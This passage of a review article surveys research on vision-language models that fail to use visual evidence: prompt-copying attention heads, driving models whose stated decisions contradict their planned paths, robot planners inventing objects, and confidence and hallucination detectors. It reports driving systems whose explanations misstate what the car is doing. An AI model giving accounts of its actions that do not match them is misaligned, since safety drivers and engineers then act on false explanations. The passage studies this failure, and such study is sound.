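They next replaced the hidden states for the blue banana at a middle layer with those for the yellow one. Replacing the states of all the tokens changed 60 to 84 per cent of the answers from the colour in the image to the usual colour, while replacing only the last token's state changed at most 1 per cent. Nearly all of the effect came from the image tokens. This is expected, because inserting the states for a yellow banana is much like showing the model a yellow banana from that layer on. The experiment shows that image information at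 that layer influences the answer, but not why it sometimes has too little influence.

A more relevant test is whether strengthening the colour signal corrects wrong answers. The researchers added the average difference between unusual and normal images to the hidden states of three models, and also tried a more selective version. The best result was a gain of 3.8 percentage points, from 83.6 to 87.4 per cent. Strengthening the signal can correct some errors, but most remained.

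In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three VLMs on twelve benchmarks and found that evidence for the correct answer was readable in the middle layers but had little effect on the output until the final ones. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examined questions that could not be answered from the image provided. Using a model's hidden states just before it answered, the researchers could rank an answerable question above an unanswerable one about 90 per cent of the time, yet models often answered the unanswerable questions anyway. They suggest that training rewards helpful answers, which biases models towards answering regardless of what their hidden states contain.

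### Heads that copy the prompt

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (January 2026) uses experiments on attention heads to show how a false statement can displace visual evidence. The researchers chose pictures whose objects a model had counted correctly, then asked it to describe too many, such as four waterlilies in a picture of three. The three models usually gave the true number when there were two to four objects, but with more than four they accepted the false number up to 80 to 90 per cent of the time. One described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine. The models had been less certain of their own counts when there were more objects.

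The researchers then replaced individual heads' outputs with their averages, which removes any information each head carries about a particular prompt. Three heads in one model and ten in each of the other two had a very large effect.

| Answers to prompts with a false number (%) | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the false number, before | 42.6 | 56.5 | 64.1 |
| Gave the false number, after | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10.2 |
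| Gave the true number, before | 45.7 | 37.7 | 30.5 |
| Gave the true number, after | 77.8 | 70.7 | 70.9 |

Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers had little effect. Ordinary counting stayed about as accurate as before or improved, and the models could still copy a sentence when the task required it. Switching off the same heads also made the models less likely to accept a false colour, though the effect was much smaller in Janus-Pro than in the others.

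The experiment shows that the correct count was still available when the prompt contained a false one, and that a few heads made the models more likely to give the false number. It does not reveal hidden perception, because the models had already counted the objects correctly. Many of these heads are in the first layer of the language model. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, which share a language model but have different image encoders, also share half of their ten most influential heads. The copying of the false number therefore seems to come largely from the language model. All three models had about 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may work differently.

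### Heads that choose between sources

Hua and colleagues asked models to report either an image or a conflicting caption, and also looked for the attention heads responsible. Probes on the later layers could recover what each input contained and whether the two agreed. But the inputs were not equally prominent, and models were more accurate when their hidden states grouped more strongly by the requested input than by the other one, with a correlation of 0.94 across models, datasets and requests.

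Researchers found attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL, which they call router heads, that favour whichever input the prompt requests. Multiplying the output of one such head by ten raised accuracy on one dataset from 91.7 to 95.2 per cent for images and from 86.0 to 92.3 per cent for captions. On CIFAR-10, where the model often reported the caption by mistake, accuracy for images rose from 34.5 to 44.5 per cent. However, accuracy in reporting captions about bird colours fell by 4.9 points.

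Other heads always promoted the same input. Amplifying one image head improved image reports on the first dataset by 4.6 points but worsened caption reports by 31.0 points. Such a head does not help an engineer who does not know in advance which source is right. A router head has a similar limitation, because it follows the instruction and does not detect whether the camera or the object list is wrong.

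Visual evidence can also override a model's stored knowledge. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave two models unfinished sentences such as "The wolf is howling at the". With text alone, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78 per cent. When they added a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, "moon" fell to 17 per cent and "sun" rose to 26 per cent.

Of the attention heads identified, 20 favoured the image and 20 favoured stored knowledge, mostly in the final layers. Weakening the first group's attention to the image and strengthening the second group's attention to the text raised the share of answers based on stored knowledge from 27 to 74 per cent in LLaVA-NeXT. The opposite change lowered it to 16 per cent. Changing 100 random heads had little effect. Weakening the image heads did not change accuracy on ordinary questions about images, so these heads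 seem to matter mainly when the image conflicts with stored knowledge.

### Unused evidence or unreadable evidence

The head experiments and the blue banana support the view that models often have the right evidence but fail to use it. For motion readings written as numerals, Zhang and colleagues concluded instead that the evidence barely reaches the decision. Both conclusions could be correct because they concern different inputs. A VLM learns to connect pictures of blue things with the word "blue", but a language model probably learns little about motion readings.

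The results of removing the misleading text's influence fit this explanation. When researchers switched off the heads that copied a false number, the models gave the true count more than 70 per cent of the time. In the motion experiment, removing the effect of the wearer's claim mostly left the models guessing. The comparison is imperfect because only the counting experiment included a prior check that the models could read the evidence.

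*Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (2026) found that probes could classify series of measurements from a model's hidden states, often within the first five layers, when the model could not do so in response to a prompt. The paper attributes this failure to the way models produce answers, not to a lack of internal information.

A probe trained on labelled readings can learn what the numbers mean even if the model has not. Early hidden states still contain much of the original input, so the probe may learn from the labels that a large spread in acceleration means walking. Its accuracy would then show that the hidden states contain information about the readings, not that the model can interpret them.

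One way to separate the two diagnoses is to train the probe on sentences such as "the person is walking" and "the person is sitting", then test it on prompts that contain only numerals. Because the probe never trains on numerals, it can succeed only if the model itself has converted the readings into something similar to its representation of the words. Researchers would then add the same false claim, "I'm sitting at my desk", to readings from different activities, so that the claim gives no clue to the correct answer. Finally, they would block the claim's influence and see what the model answers.

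| Test | If the model understands the readings but does not use them | If the model never understood the readings |
|---|---|---|
| Readings alone | Usually names the right activity | Guesses |
| Probe trained on sentences, tested on readings | Finds the right activity | Performs at chance |
| Claim present but its influence blocked | Follows the readings | Guesses |

A failed probe would be weaker evidence than a successful one, since a model might represent the same activity differently when it reads numerals. The results could also fit neither column exactly, because a model might understand the readings well enough for the probe to succeed but still be unable to name the activity.

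Researchers should run the same tests on the health indicators. The two Qwen models evidently understood some of these indicators, so their errors may include cases where a model understood the reading but gave an answer that didn't match it.

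## Unsupported statements and actions in driving and robotics

In a car or a robot, a model's output leads to movement. The movement can lose touch with the evidence at three links.

| Link | Example of a break |
|---|---|
| Scene to statement | A pedestrian is crossing, and the model states that the road is clear. |
| Statement to decision | The model states that a pedestrian is crossing and decides to keep its speed. |
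| Decision to motion | The model decides to slow down, and the path it plans speeds up. |

A driving system's explanations and actions can fail separately. The car may brake for a pedestrian its explanation never mentions, or fail to brake for one its explanation describes correctly. Locating the fault therefore requires checking both the explanation and the action.

### Invented objects, omissions and misjudged safety

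*Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (Cheng and Li, January 2026) defines three errors that a model can make about a street scene. A hallucinated object is one that the model mentions but that is not in the scene. A critical omission is a failure to mention a safety-critical object that is present, such as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a traffic sign. A model misjudges safety when it wrongly answers a question such as "Is it safe to proceed forward?"

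They measure the first two as follows:

hallucination rate = absent kinds of object mentioned ÷ all kinds of object mentioned, averaged over images

critical omission rate = images whose description leaves out at least one critical kind of object ÷ all images.

If an image shows cars, a cyclist and a pedestrian, and a model mentions cars, a cyclist and a bus, its hallucination rate for that image is one third because one of the three things it mentions isn't there. The image also counts as a critical omission because the model doesn't mention the pedestrian.

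Cheng and Li tested three models on street photographs that had been darkened, blurred or partly covered. They present the work as a study of degraded segmentation. In segmentation, a perception module assigns every pixel to a class such as road or person. However, the models received only the photographs, so the experiment does not show how a language model responds to a faulty segmentation.

The omission rates were already 94, 92 and 72 per cent on undamaged photographs, and covering part of the picture lowered the 94 per cent rate to between 80 and 84 per cent. Damage to the images therefore can't explain most of the omissions. The prompt was only to describe the scene, and even a good description of a busy junction may leave out a traffic sign. Two of the models also picked a fixed number of objects from a list instead of writing descriptions.

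The safety figures have a similar problem. Qwen2-VL was scored as misjudging safety in 98 to 100 per cent of cases, but ambiguous responses counted as failures, and only 2 to 22 per cent of its responses contained a clear yes or no. The definitions are therefore more useful than the rates.

### Driving questions without a view of the road

DriveBench is a much larger test of whether a model's statements are based on the scene. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced it, with 20,498 questions about 19,200 images. The study covered 12 VLMs in 17 settings: clean images, 15 kinds of image corruption (such as fog, darkness and lost frames), and no usable image.

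One type of question gives an object's position in a camera image and asks whether the object is going ahead, turning left or turning right. People answered 93.3 per cent of these questions correctly with clean images. GPT-4o scored 59.0 per cent with clean images and 59.5 per cent with no images. Of the seven models compared, four lost less than 3 percentage points when the images were removed, LLaVA-NeXT lost 20.5, and Phi-3 and the largest Qwen2-VL model each lost about 37.

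As in the image-removal tests on medical questions, an unchanged score has more than one possible cause. A model can guess from the question's wording, because an object in the middle of the front camera's image is probably a car driving ahead. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" whatever the image showed, and its larger version scored 50.0 per cent with and without images. The other models scored only 54.5 to 60.0 per cent with clean images, so most of them had little visual accuracy to lose. Their scores are better evidence that they read motion poorly from a single image than that they resist bad weather.

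The problem can be even harder to detect in free-text answers. Xie and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo grade the answers with a detailed rubric. GPT-4o's answers about the car's own behaviour scored 45.4 out of 100 with clean images and 50.0 without images. The grader evidently gave credit for plausible descriptions of ordinary driving.

The models sometimes acknowledged poor visibility when a question mentioned it. Adding the type of damage to the question lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 13 points for dark images and 14 points for heavily compressed ones, and some models began to say they could not tell how the object was moving. Xie and colleagues conclude that models are aware of the damage but acknowledge it only when prompted. The drop in accuracy is partly desirable, because declining to answer is often right when the image is unreadable. But it is weak evidence of awareness, since the word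 "snow" in a question may make a model more cautious whatever the image shows. Asking the models to identify the damage is a better test, and GPT-4o did so correctly 40 per cent of the time and the best model 52 per cent.

### Robots and objects that are not there

A household robot's planner often receives the scene as a text list of objects and their states. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a task does not fit that list. They gave 12 language models 2,574 prompts from two simulated environments. Each model had to convert an instruction into formal goals, such as "the soap is inside the washing machine", for other software to carry out.

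The researchers created four kinds of mismatch. They added an absent object to the instruction, removed a necessary object from the scene, replaced object names with synonyms, or replaced the whole scene with an unrelated one. The table shows results from VirtualHome, the harder of the two environments.

| Invented objects as a share of all objects named (%) | Original prompt | Absent object added to task | Needed object removed | Objects renamed | Unrelated scene |
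|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.4 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 16.2 | 52.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

Nearly every model invented objects most often when all the objects in the task were missing from the scene. Told to place a book on the shelf in a scene containing only a scanner, a table and a floor, one model still set the goal of having the book on the shelf. The correct response was an empty plan. Gemini 2.5 Flash invented objects less often with its reasoning mode off (18.4 per cent) than with it on (36.0 per cent).

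Claude was an exception, with its highest rate on renamed objects, but this condition measures a milder error. If the scene contains a "pail" and the plan mentions a "bucket", the model has identified a real object but used a name that the robot's software may not recognise, so the plan could fail.

In a small test, three VLMs received a scene as an image, as text or as both, along with a task that mentioned an absent object. Gemma-3-12B included the absent object 37 per cent of the time with the image, 33 per cent with the text and 24 per cent with both. The other two models also included it most often with the image alone and least often with both. The object was absent from both the image and the text, so the result doesn't show that two sources help when they conflict.

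### A model that contradicts its own detector

A system can also make an unsupported statement when its perception module got the scene right. Zhang, Shum and Breckon examined this in *Commit2Drive* (November 2026), using ORION, a driving model that contains object detectors, a language model and a path planner. They ran ORION in a simulator, where the true position of every road user is known, and asked its language model about facts that the detectors also reported.

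One of these facts was whether there was a hazard, defined as a road user who would meet the front of the car within three seconds if everyone kept the same speed and direction. The detectors were right on 95.5 per cent of the scored frames and the language model on 87.0 per cent. They disagreed on 12.9 per cent, and the language model was wrong in 84 per cent of those cases. Disagreements were rarer in simple scenes (3.7 per cent) than in complex ones (14.8 per cent).

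In 1,000 such frames, the language model's output would contradict the detectors' in about 129. The language model would be wrong in 108 of these and the detectors in 21. The language model would be wrong in 130 frames overall, so both would be wrong in about 22. Software that compared the two outputs would catch most of the language model's errors about hazards, but would miss those 22.

The detectors were no better than the language model at judging whether a red light applied to the car. Both were right about 95.5 per cent of the time, and each was at fault in about half of their disagreements. The hazard figures cover only 8,950 of 26,638 frames because they exclude borderline cases. They also don't separate hazards that the language model missed from hazards that it invented, although the two errors have very different consequences for a driver.

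### Correct statements, wrong decisions

*HEAL* includes a clear case of a model making a decision that did not follow from its own statement. A robot was told to pick up a cat and stroke it, but the scene contained no cat. The model wrote that there was no cat and that it could not fulfil the goal, then set the goal of picking up some clothes and holding them. In another case, the task was to turn on a washing machine that was not there, and the model turned on the shower. Neither plan contained an invented object, so both would have passed a test that only counts invented objects.

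In *Drive-P2D*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how closely driving decisions follow from perception. They wrote 6,650 questions about objects, whole scenes and driving decisions, often several about the same image. GPT-4.1 identified the object that mattered most for the decision in 67 per cent of cases and chose the best action in 57 per cent.

For two sizes of Qwen model, correlations between scores at the different levels were mostly between −0.2 and 0.2. A model that answered the perception questions about a scene correctly was therefore only slightly more likely, if at all, to choose the right action. These weak correlations suggest, but don't prove, that the models chose actions without using their perception of the scene. The right action might have depended on something the perception questions didn't cover, and a cautious default such as slowing down can be right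 even when the model has misinterpreted the scene.

Tang and colleagues also tested models on 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes. A model with 60 per cent accuracy would get both images right in 36 per cent of pairs if its errors on the two were independent. Almost all the models got both right less often than they would have with independent errors. That would happen if a small detail changed the right decision but the models gave the same answer to both images.

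### Stated decisions and planned paths

Some driving models produce a short decision in words and a path for the next few seconds. Zhang and colleagues compared the decision with the path in three existing models. Their software classifies a path as stopping, slowing, keeping speed or accelerating, based on the speed at its end, and checks whether this matches the stated decision. The share of frames with a mismatch is the "say-do gap". The "say-exec gap" compares the stated decision with what the car actually did over the same period.

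| Frames with a mismatch (%) | Speed decision, planned path | Speed decision, actual motion | Yielding, planned path | Yielding, actual motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindDrive | 83.5 | 69.6 | 19.8 | 59.9 |
| ORION | – | – | 23.8 | 65.7 |
| SimLingo | 49.3 | 21.0 | 43.4 | 16.1 |
| Commit2Drive | 1.8 | 52.4 | 0.8 | 39.8 |

(A car yields if it stops or slows. ORION states no separate speed decision. The Commit2Drive figures come from ten routes and the others from 219 or 220.)

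MindDrive's 83.5 per cent figure overstates how often its stated decisions conflict with its planned paths. Three of its seven possible decisions are to maintain a slow, moderate or fast speed, and the researchers counted all three as keeping the current speed. If the model chooses "maintain moderate speed" while the car is stationary and then plans to accelerate to a moderate speed, that counts as a contradiction. The most common mismatch was a decision to maintain speed paired with a path that accelerated.

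The yielding columns avoid this problem, but their rates of disagreement can be low by chance. If a model outputs "do not yield" on 90 per cent of frames and, independently, a plan not to yield on 90 per cent, the two will disagree on only 18 per cent. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide the observed rate of disagreement by the rate expected from unrelated outputs, so that 1 means no connection. For yielding, MindDrive's result was 0.84 and ORION's was 0.97, which means ORION's stated decision was almost useless as a guide to its plan.

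The stated decision was usually worse than the path. In recorded drives, MindDrive's stated decision matched the reference driver on 33 per cent of frames, while its path matched on 71 per cent. This is partly because of the training data, in which the stated decision matched what the reference driver did over the next three seconds on only 40 per cent of frames. Later training rewarded good paths and did little to correct the stated decisions.

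SimLingo is an exception to this pattern. Its commentary matched its planned path on only about half of the frames, but matched the car's actual motion far more often. Commentary that disagrees with the plan therefore isn't always wrong.

### Making the path follow the decision

Zhang and colleagues propose Commit2Drive as a remedy. Its software first writes the detectors' output as short sentences, such as "Traffic light: red, affects ego", where "ego" is the car itself. If a red light applies to the car, the software rules out keeping speed or accelerating. The language model then chooses among the remaining decisions and adds a target, such as stopping within 16 metres. A planner generates the path from the decision and the target.

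A planner that is given a driving decision can learn to ignore it. In recorded driving, each scene comes with one path and already determines the decision, so the planner can copy the path from the scene alone without doing worse in training. The researchers prove this formally. To prevent it, they created alternative versions of each recorded path in which the car takes the same route but stops, slows, keeps its speed or accelerates. They discarded versions in which the car hit another road user or broke a traffic rule. The planner then had to produce different paths for the same scene, and only the decision determined which one was correct.

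When the researchers forced a different decision, Commit2Drive's path followed it on at least 99 per cent of frames, compared with 27 to 30 per cent for MindDrive. When trained without the alternative paths, the planner followed every possible decision on only 32 per cent of frames.

A planner trained with alternative paths follows decisions more closely, including bad ones. In tests on recorded drives, its planned paths led to collisions in 0.50 per cent of cases when it received the reference driver's decision, and in 1.31 per cent when an earlier version of the language model decided. For the planner trained without alternative paths, the figures were 1.08 and 1.16 per cent. Training with alternative paths therefore made the planner much safer with good decisions but no safer with the model's own. In the simulator, however, it raised the driving score from 73.6 to 76.5 out of 100, so following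 decisions more closely did not make the driving worse overall.

The final version scored 78.5. MindDrive scored 73.2 on the same computer and 78.0 in its own paper, so it is uncertain whether driving improved, although consistency did. SimLingo, which used different training data, scored 85.1 despite its large say-do gap.

With Commit2Drive, the car's motion still differed from the stated decision on 52.4 per cent of frames. The model replans at every step, so it may change a decision half a second after outputting it. Some of these changes are sensible, for example when a pedestrian steps out just after a decision to maintain speed.

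The remedy also relies on the detectors. The software includes only objects with a detection score above 0.3, and writes "Objects: none" if there aren't any. The pedestrian at dusk, with a score of 0.42, would appear in this text. If the score were 0.25, the text would omit the pedestrian, and the decision and the path would both be wrong even though they agreed with each other.

### Editing the explanation

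*GridDriver* (Winter, Engel and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether a driving model's explanation affects its plan. The system combines six camera views into a map of the surroundings, which a small language model uses to plan a path and write a one-sentence explanation. The researchers kept the scene fixed, altered the explanation and measured the change in length of the path planned for the next three seconds.

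| Inserted text | Frames | Change in path length, with car's own motion as input (m) | Without it (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian warning, pedestrian present | 578 | −0.46 | −0.78 |
| Pedestrian warning, no pedestrian | 2,113 | −0.49 | −0.74 |
| "Road ahead is free", road free | 493 | +0.64 | +0.39 |
| "Road ahead is free", road blocked | 386 | +0.55 | +0.21 |
| Generic text, car stopped | 879 | +0.96 | +1.10 |

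A false pedestrian warning shortened the planned path as much as a true one, and a false statement that the road was clear lengthened it, so the text influenced the plan even when it contradicted the scene. The equal effect of true and false warnings is not conclusive on its own, because the original plan may already have allowed for a real pedestrian.

The changes were small. Half a metre is 2 per cent of the 25 metres a car covers in three seconds at 30 km/h, much too little to count as braking for a pedestrian. For a stopped car, generic text lengthened the path by about a metre, which suggests that the presence of a sentence matters as well as its meaning. Winter and colleagues suspect that explanations in the training data often appear when a car sets off.

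The researchers made these edits only with GridDriver writing its explanation before its plan, so that the plan could depend on the explanation. For the benchmarks and on a real research vehicle, the model wrote the plan first. In that order, a false sentence about a pedestrian in the explanation comes too late to change the plan.

### Does an ignored explanation matter?

Someone who cares only about the driving could argue that a mismatch between a model's words and its actions does not matter. MindDrive's paths were right more than twice as often as its words, so its passengers benefited from the weak connection between them. SimLingo had the best driving score in the comparison, although its commentary often disagreed with its plan. Forcing a good planner to follow poor commentary would make the car more dangerous.

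People act on the explanations a driving system gives. A safety driver who reads "slowing for pedestrian" may wait a second longer before braking, and an engineer who trusts a wrong explanation may look for a fault in the wrong component. In one of GridDriver's test drives, the explanation attributed a slowdown to a moving vehicle, although the surrounding cars were parked and the likelier reason was a dead end at a construction site. The research vehicle displayed such explanations to passengers and read them aloud. In a check of 200 frames from a public dataset, the explanation's main statement was correct 87 per cent of the time.

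An explanation that has no effect on the driving is best treated as a second model's guess about the driving model. If nobody needs that guess, leaving it out is safer than displaying it as the car's reason.

In one simulated run, MindDrive detected a pedestrian and stated that it would maintain its speed, but planned to accelerate. It hit the pedestrian 0.8 seconds later. A different statement would probably not have prevented the collision, because in a separate test all seven of MindDrive's candidate paths amounted to the same speed decision on 86 per cent of frames. To attribute a real accident to an unsupported statement, investigators would need records of the sensor signal, the detections, the text and the plan, and evidence that a different statement would have changed the car's motion.

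### Predicting hazards in missing parts of the image

A strict rule against going beyond the evidence would prevent some useful inferences. When dirt or a fault blocks part of a car's camera view, treating the missing area as empty is dangerous, but always stopping can block traffic. *Combating Partial Perception Deficit in Autonomous Driving with Multimodal LLM Commonsense* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents LLM-RCO, a system that tries to infer what the missing area may contain.

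In LLM-RCO, a VLM receives recent frames from several cameras and predicts what object is hidden and how it is moving, for example a bicycle approaching at constant speed. It also chooses whether to move on cautiously or to stop, observe and then move. The system then plans a short series of actions, each with a condition. Before each action, ordinary code checks that the missing area has not shifted between frames. It also adds up the area of the missing regions and any detected road users, and treats a total above 5 per cent of the image as an immediate hazard. If the condition for an action no longer holds, the system makes a new plan. Hu and colleagues report better driving scores in a simulator when LLM-RCO took over from two existing driving systems.

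Some of these predictions are well supported. If a cyclist was riding towards the car one second before the view disappeared, the cyclist is probably still there. If the area has been black from the start, the surroundings suggest only that a cyclist might be there, just as a pedestrian might be behind the parked van.

The test conditions make this difference hard to measure. The researchers made the gaps by covering traffic lights, stop signs, pedestrians and bicycles, and they hid the same kinds of object in the training videos. Every gap hid something important, so a model could do well by learning that a black patch means a hazard. On a real car, dirt will usually hide a wall or an empty stretch of road. Adding gaps that cover nothing important would show whether the predictions depend on the earlier frames and the surroundings.

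### Inventing a hazard and omitting one

Both errors are failures of grounding, but on the road they rarely do equal harm. Let p be the probability that a hazard is present, and let R be the harm from failing to react to a real hazard divided by the harm from reacting to one that isn't there. Reacting is worthwhile when

p × R > 1 − p, or p > 1 ÷ (1 + R).

Suppose that driving on towards a real pedestrian is 999 times as harmful as slowing down for nobody. The car should then slow down whenever the probability of a pedestrian is above 0.1 per cent. An emergency stop with a lorry close behind can injure people even if the road ahead is empty, so it requires a higher probability. If missing the pedestrian is only nine times as harmful as a needless emergency stop, the threshold for stopping is 10 per cent. At a probability of 4 per cent, the car should slow down but not brake hard. The planner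 can't make this choice if it receives only "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", without a probability.

For a household robot, inventing an object can be more dangerous than overlooking one. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of an instruction to put the knives in a dishwasher that does not exist. A planner that invents the dishwasher could have the robot leave the knives in an empty cabinet, while one that overlooks a real dishwasher would only leave the job undone. But if the robot detects what might be a child on the floor, it should still act as if the child is there.

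## Detecting unsupported conclusions while a system runs

Unlike in a laboratory test, nobody knows the right answer yet when a system is running, so software has to use other signs to detect unsupported conclusions. The model's confidence, the obvious sign, can be high even when the prompt itself is wrong, as in the example of an object list that wrongly contains "no pedestrian".

### Calibration and its limits

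Researchers usually measure calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It is 90 per cent confident in 100 of its answers, of which 70 are right, and 60 per cent confident in the other 100, of which 50 are right. Then

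ECE = 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.70| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.50| = 0.15.

A model's confidence can have an ECE of 0 and still be useless for detecting wrong answers. If a model is right 99 per cent of the time and always reports 99 per cent confidence, its ECE is 0, but it is just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. AUROC measures how well a warning score separates wrong answers from right ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

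*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports that the confidence Qwen2-VL-2B stated was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.49), while an internal confidence signal reached 0.92. Calibration graphs could not distinguish the two measures. The model was 99 per cent accurate on clean images, so both AUROC figures depend on few errors, but the gap between them is large.

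A model's stated confidence may also have little to do with the reasoning that precedes it. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) reported that a vision-language model can repeatedly correct itself, reach a wrong answer and still report high confidence. They compared each model's confidence with and without access to its own reasoning, and checked whether it was more confident in correct reasoning than in flawed reasoning. Confidence depended too little on the content of the reasoning, and training to improve calibration sometimes made this worse.

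### Confidence when the evidence is poor or contradictory

Few studies directly measure the calibration of vision-language models when modalities conflict, but several related experiments are relevant. In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small and dated model, either photographs or only detailed text descriptions of them. Many sensor systems likewise replace the image with text. With the descriptions, accuracy fell from 88.3 to 72.3 per cent without a matching fall in confidence, and the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.088 to 0.254.

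Lost detail doesn't fully explain this. When an image generator drew a new picture from each description, accuracy recovered to 84.4 per cent and the ECE fell to 0.149. The new pictures could add no facts about the original photographs, so the format of the evidence must also affect the model's confidence.

A low average calibration error can hide serious overconfidence in some cases. In *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B answered yes-or-no questions about common ground between two speakers with different maps. Showing the model both maps lowered its overall expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.249 to 0.174, but raised it from 0.235 to 0.403 in cases where the right answer was "no". Grouping cases by the right answer exaggerates the problem, because even a perfectly calibrated model that answers "yes" with 90 per cent confidence is sometimes wrong, and all of those errors fall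 in the "no" group. Still, an engineer who checked only the overall ECE would miss that the model's confident errors were concentrated in that group.

Language models also make confident errors when they are given false documents. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* describes a test in which 21 language models had to tell authentic clinical guidelines from altered ones. They were right 59.4 per cent of the time. Their stated confidence averaged 0.75 when they were right and 0.65 when they were wrong. However, they stated a confidence of at least 0.90 for 35.5 per cent of their wrong choices, so an alarm set to go off below 0.90 would have missed all of those errors.

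### Do larger clinical models make more confident errors?

Yesil (1 December 2026) reported in *Model Scaling Diverges Clinical Accuracy and Safety in Radiology* that larger clinical models, longer contexts and more computation improve average accuracy but increase the risk of confident errors that contradict the evidence. The underlying study, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), supports only part of this.

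Wind and colleagues gave 34 language models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions in text, without images. A radiologist marked the wrong options that could lead to serious harm. The researchers measured confidence by asking each question repeatedly and checking how consistently the model chose the same option. They counted an answer as dangerously overconfident if it was one of the marked options and had a confidence of at least 0.80.

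| Average of 34 models (% of questions) | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence | Contradicts the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence supplied | 73.5 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 12.7 |
| Clinician's explanation | 94.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Explanation plus a distracting sentence | 92.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| One-step document search | 76.0 | 9.6 | 5.7 | 11.7 |
| Multi-step document search | 78.1 | 10.3 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
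| As much retrieved text as fits | 74.0 | 10.6 | 6.0 | 11.6 |

(The last column compares answers with the clinician's explanation, whether or not the model received it. The clinician knew the right answer when writing it, so that row is a ceiling, not a realistic system.)

Longer contexts did not have the effect that Yesil describes. Filling the context with retrieved text barely changed accuracy compared with providing no evidence, and it slightly reduced both kinds of error. Using extra computation to generate repeated answers and take a majority vote changed the averages by less than one percentage point. The multi-step search gives Yesil's claim the best support, since it was more accurate than the one-step search but produced dangerously overconfident answers more often. However, it also produced contradictions less often.

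Wind and colleagues found that more accurate models were more confident in the errors they made, by 0.40 percentage points for each point of accuracy. This result concerns how confident the errors were, not how many there were, but it is a problem for anyone who plans to use low confidence as a warning of errors. It does not show that larger models make more confident errors. Wind and colleagues call their analysis of model size descriptive, because the models also differed in training data, design and much else.

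The distracting sentence is the closest thing to conflicting evidence in this study. Adding it raised average confidence in high-risk errors from 85.4 to 88.3 per cent, but confidence should have fallen if it were a useful warning signal. The change is small, and only about seven of each model's 200 answers were high-risk errors.

### Comparing answers with and without the image

Other detectors look for evidence that the model ignored its input. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SAFE, which repeats the image-removal test for every token while the model writes. One run receives the image, and a parallel run receives zeros in place of the image vectors. The score for a token w is

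Δ = ln P(w with the image) − ln P(w without it).

If the word "bicycle" has a probability of 0.30 with the image and 0.03 without it, Δ is 2.3, so the image strongly supports the word. If the two probabilities are 0.30 and 0.28, Δ is 0.07, and the model is almost as likely to write "bicycle" without the image.

By these scores, the models relied less on the image as a description went on. Over 30 photographs, LLaVA-1.5's average Δ fell from 0.39 in the first half of a description to 0.07 in the second, and Shikra's fell from 1.13 to 0.41. Some of this decay is harmless, because a model that has correctly written that a man is riding a bicycle doesn't need the image to predict "his bicycle" in the next sentence. Still, the decay is a reason to be more suspicious of the end of a long description than the beginning.

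SAFE was weak at detecting invented objects. On 50 photographs, Δ had an AUROC of 0.588, and a version that scored whole sentences was slightly worse than chance (0.464). Entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible words, separated real objects from invented ones better than Δ did on these photographs, but in the unexpected direction. Its AUROC was 0.380, which becomes 0.620 when the score is reversed. Zhao and colleagues argue that Δ beat entropy, but that comparison uses the unreversed score.

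SAFE can also penalise low-scoring words as the model writes. On one test of 96 questions, this cut the share of answers containing hallucinations to 44 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the best alternative. However, a single language model graded the answers, and results on other tests were mixed. Zhao and colleagues warn that these gains do not justify using SAFE in medical diagnosis.

A high Δ shows only that the image affected the word. A model that mistakes a post box for a pedestrian depends on the image as much as one that sees a real pedestrian. A correct distance from radar may have a Δ near zero because the model took it from the text.

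### Attention to the model's own words

When a model describes an image, each attention head divides a total weight of 1 among a start marker, the image, the instructions and the words the model has already written. *PAS* (Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proposed the Prelim Attention Score, which is the share that goes to the model's earlier words, averaged over all heads in the first layer. If the weights for an object word average 0.35 for the image, 0.25 for the instructions and start marker, and 0.40 for the earlier words, its score is 0.40. A higher score suggests that the model invented the object.

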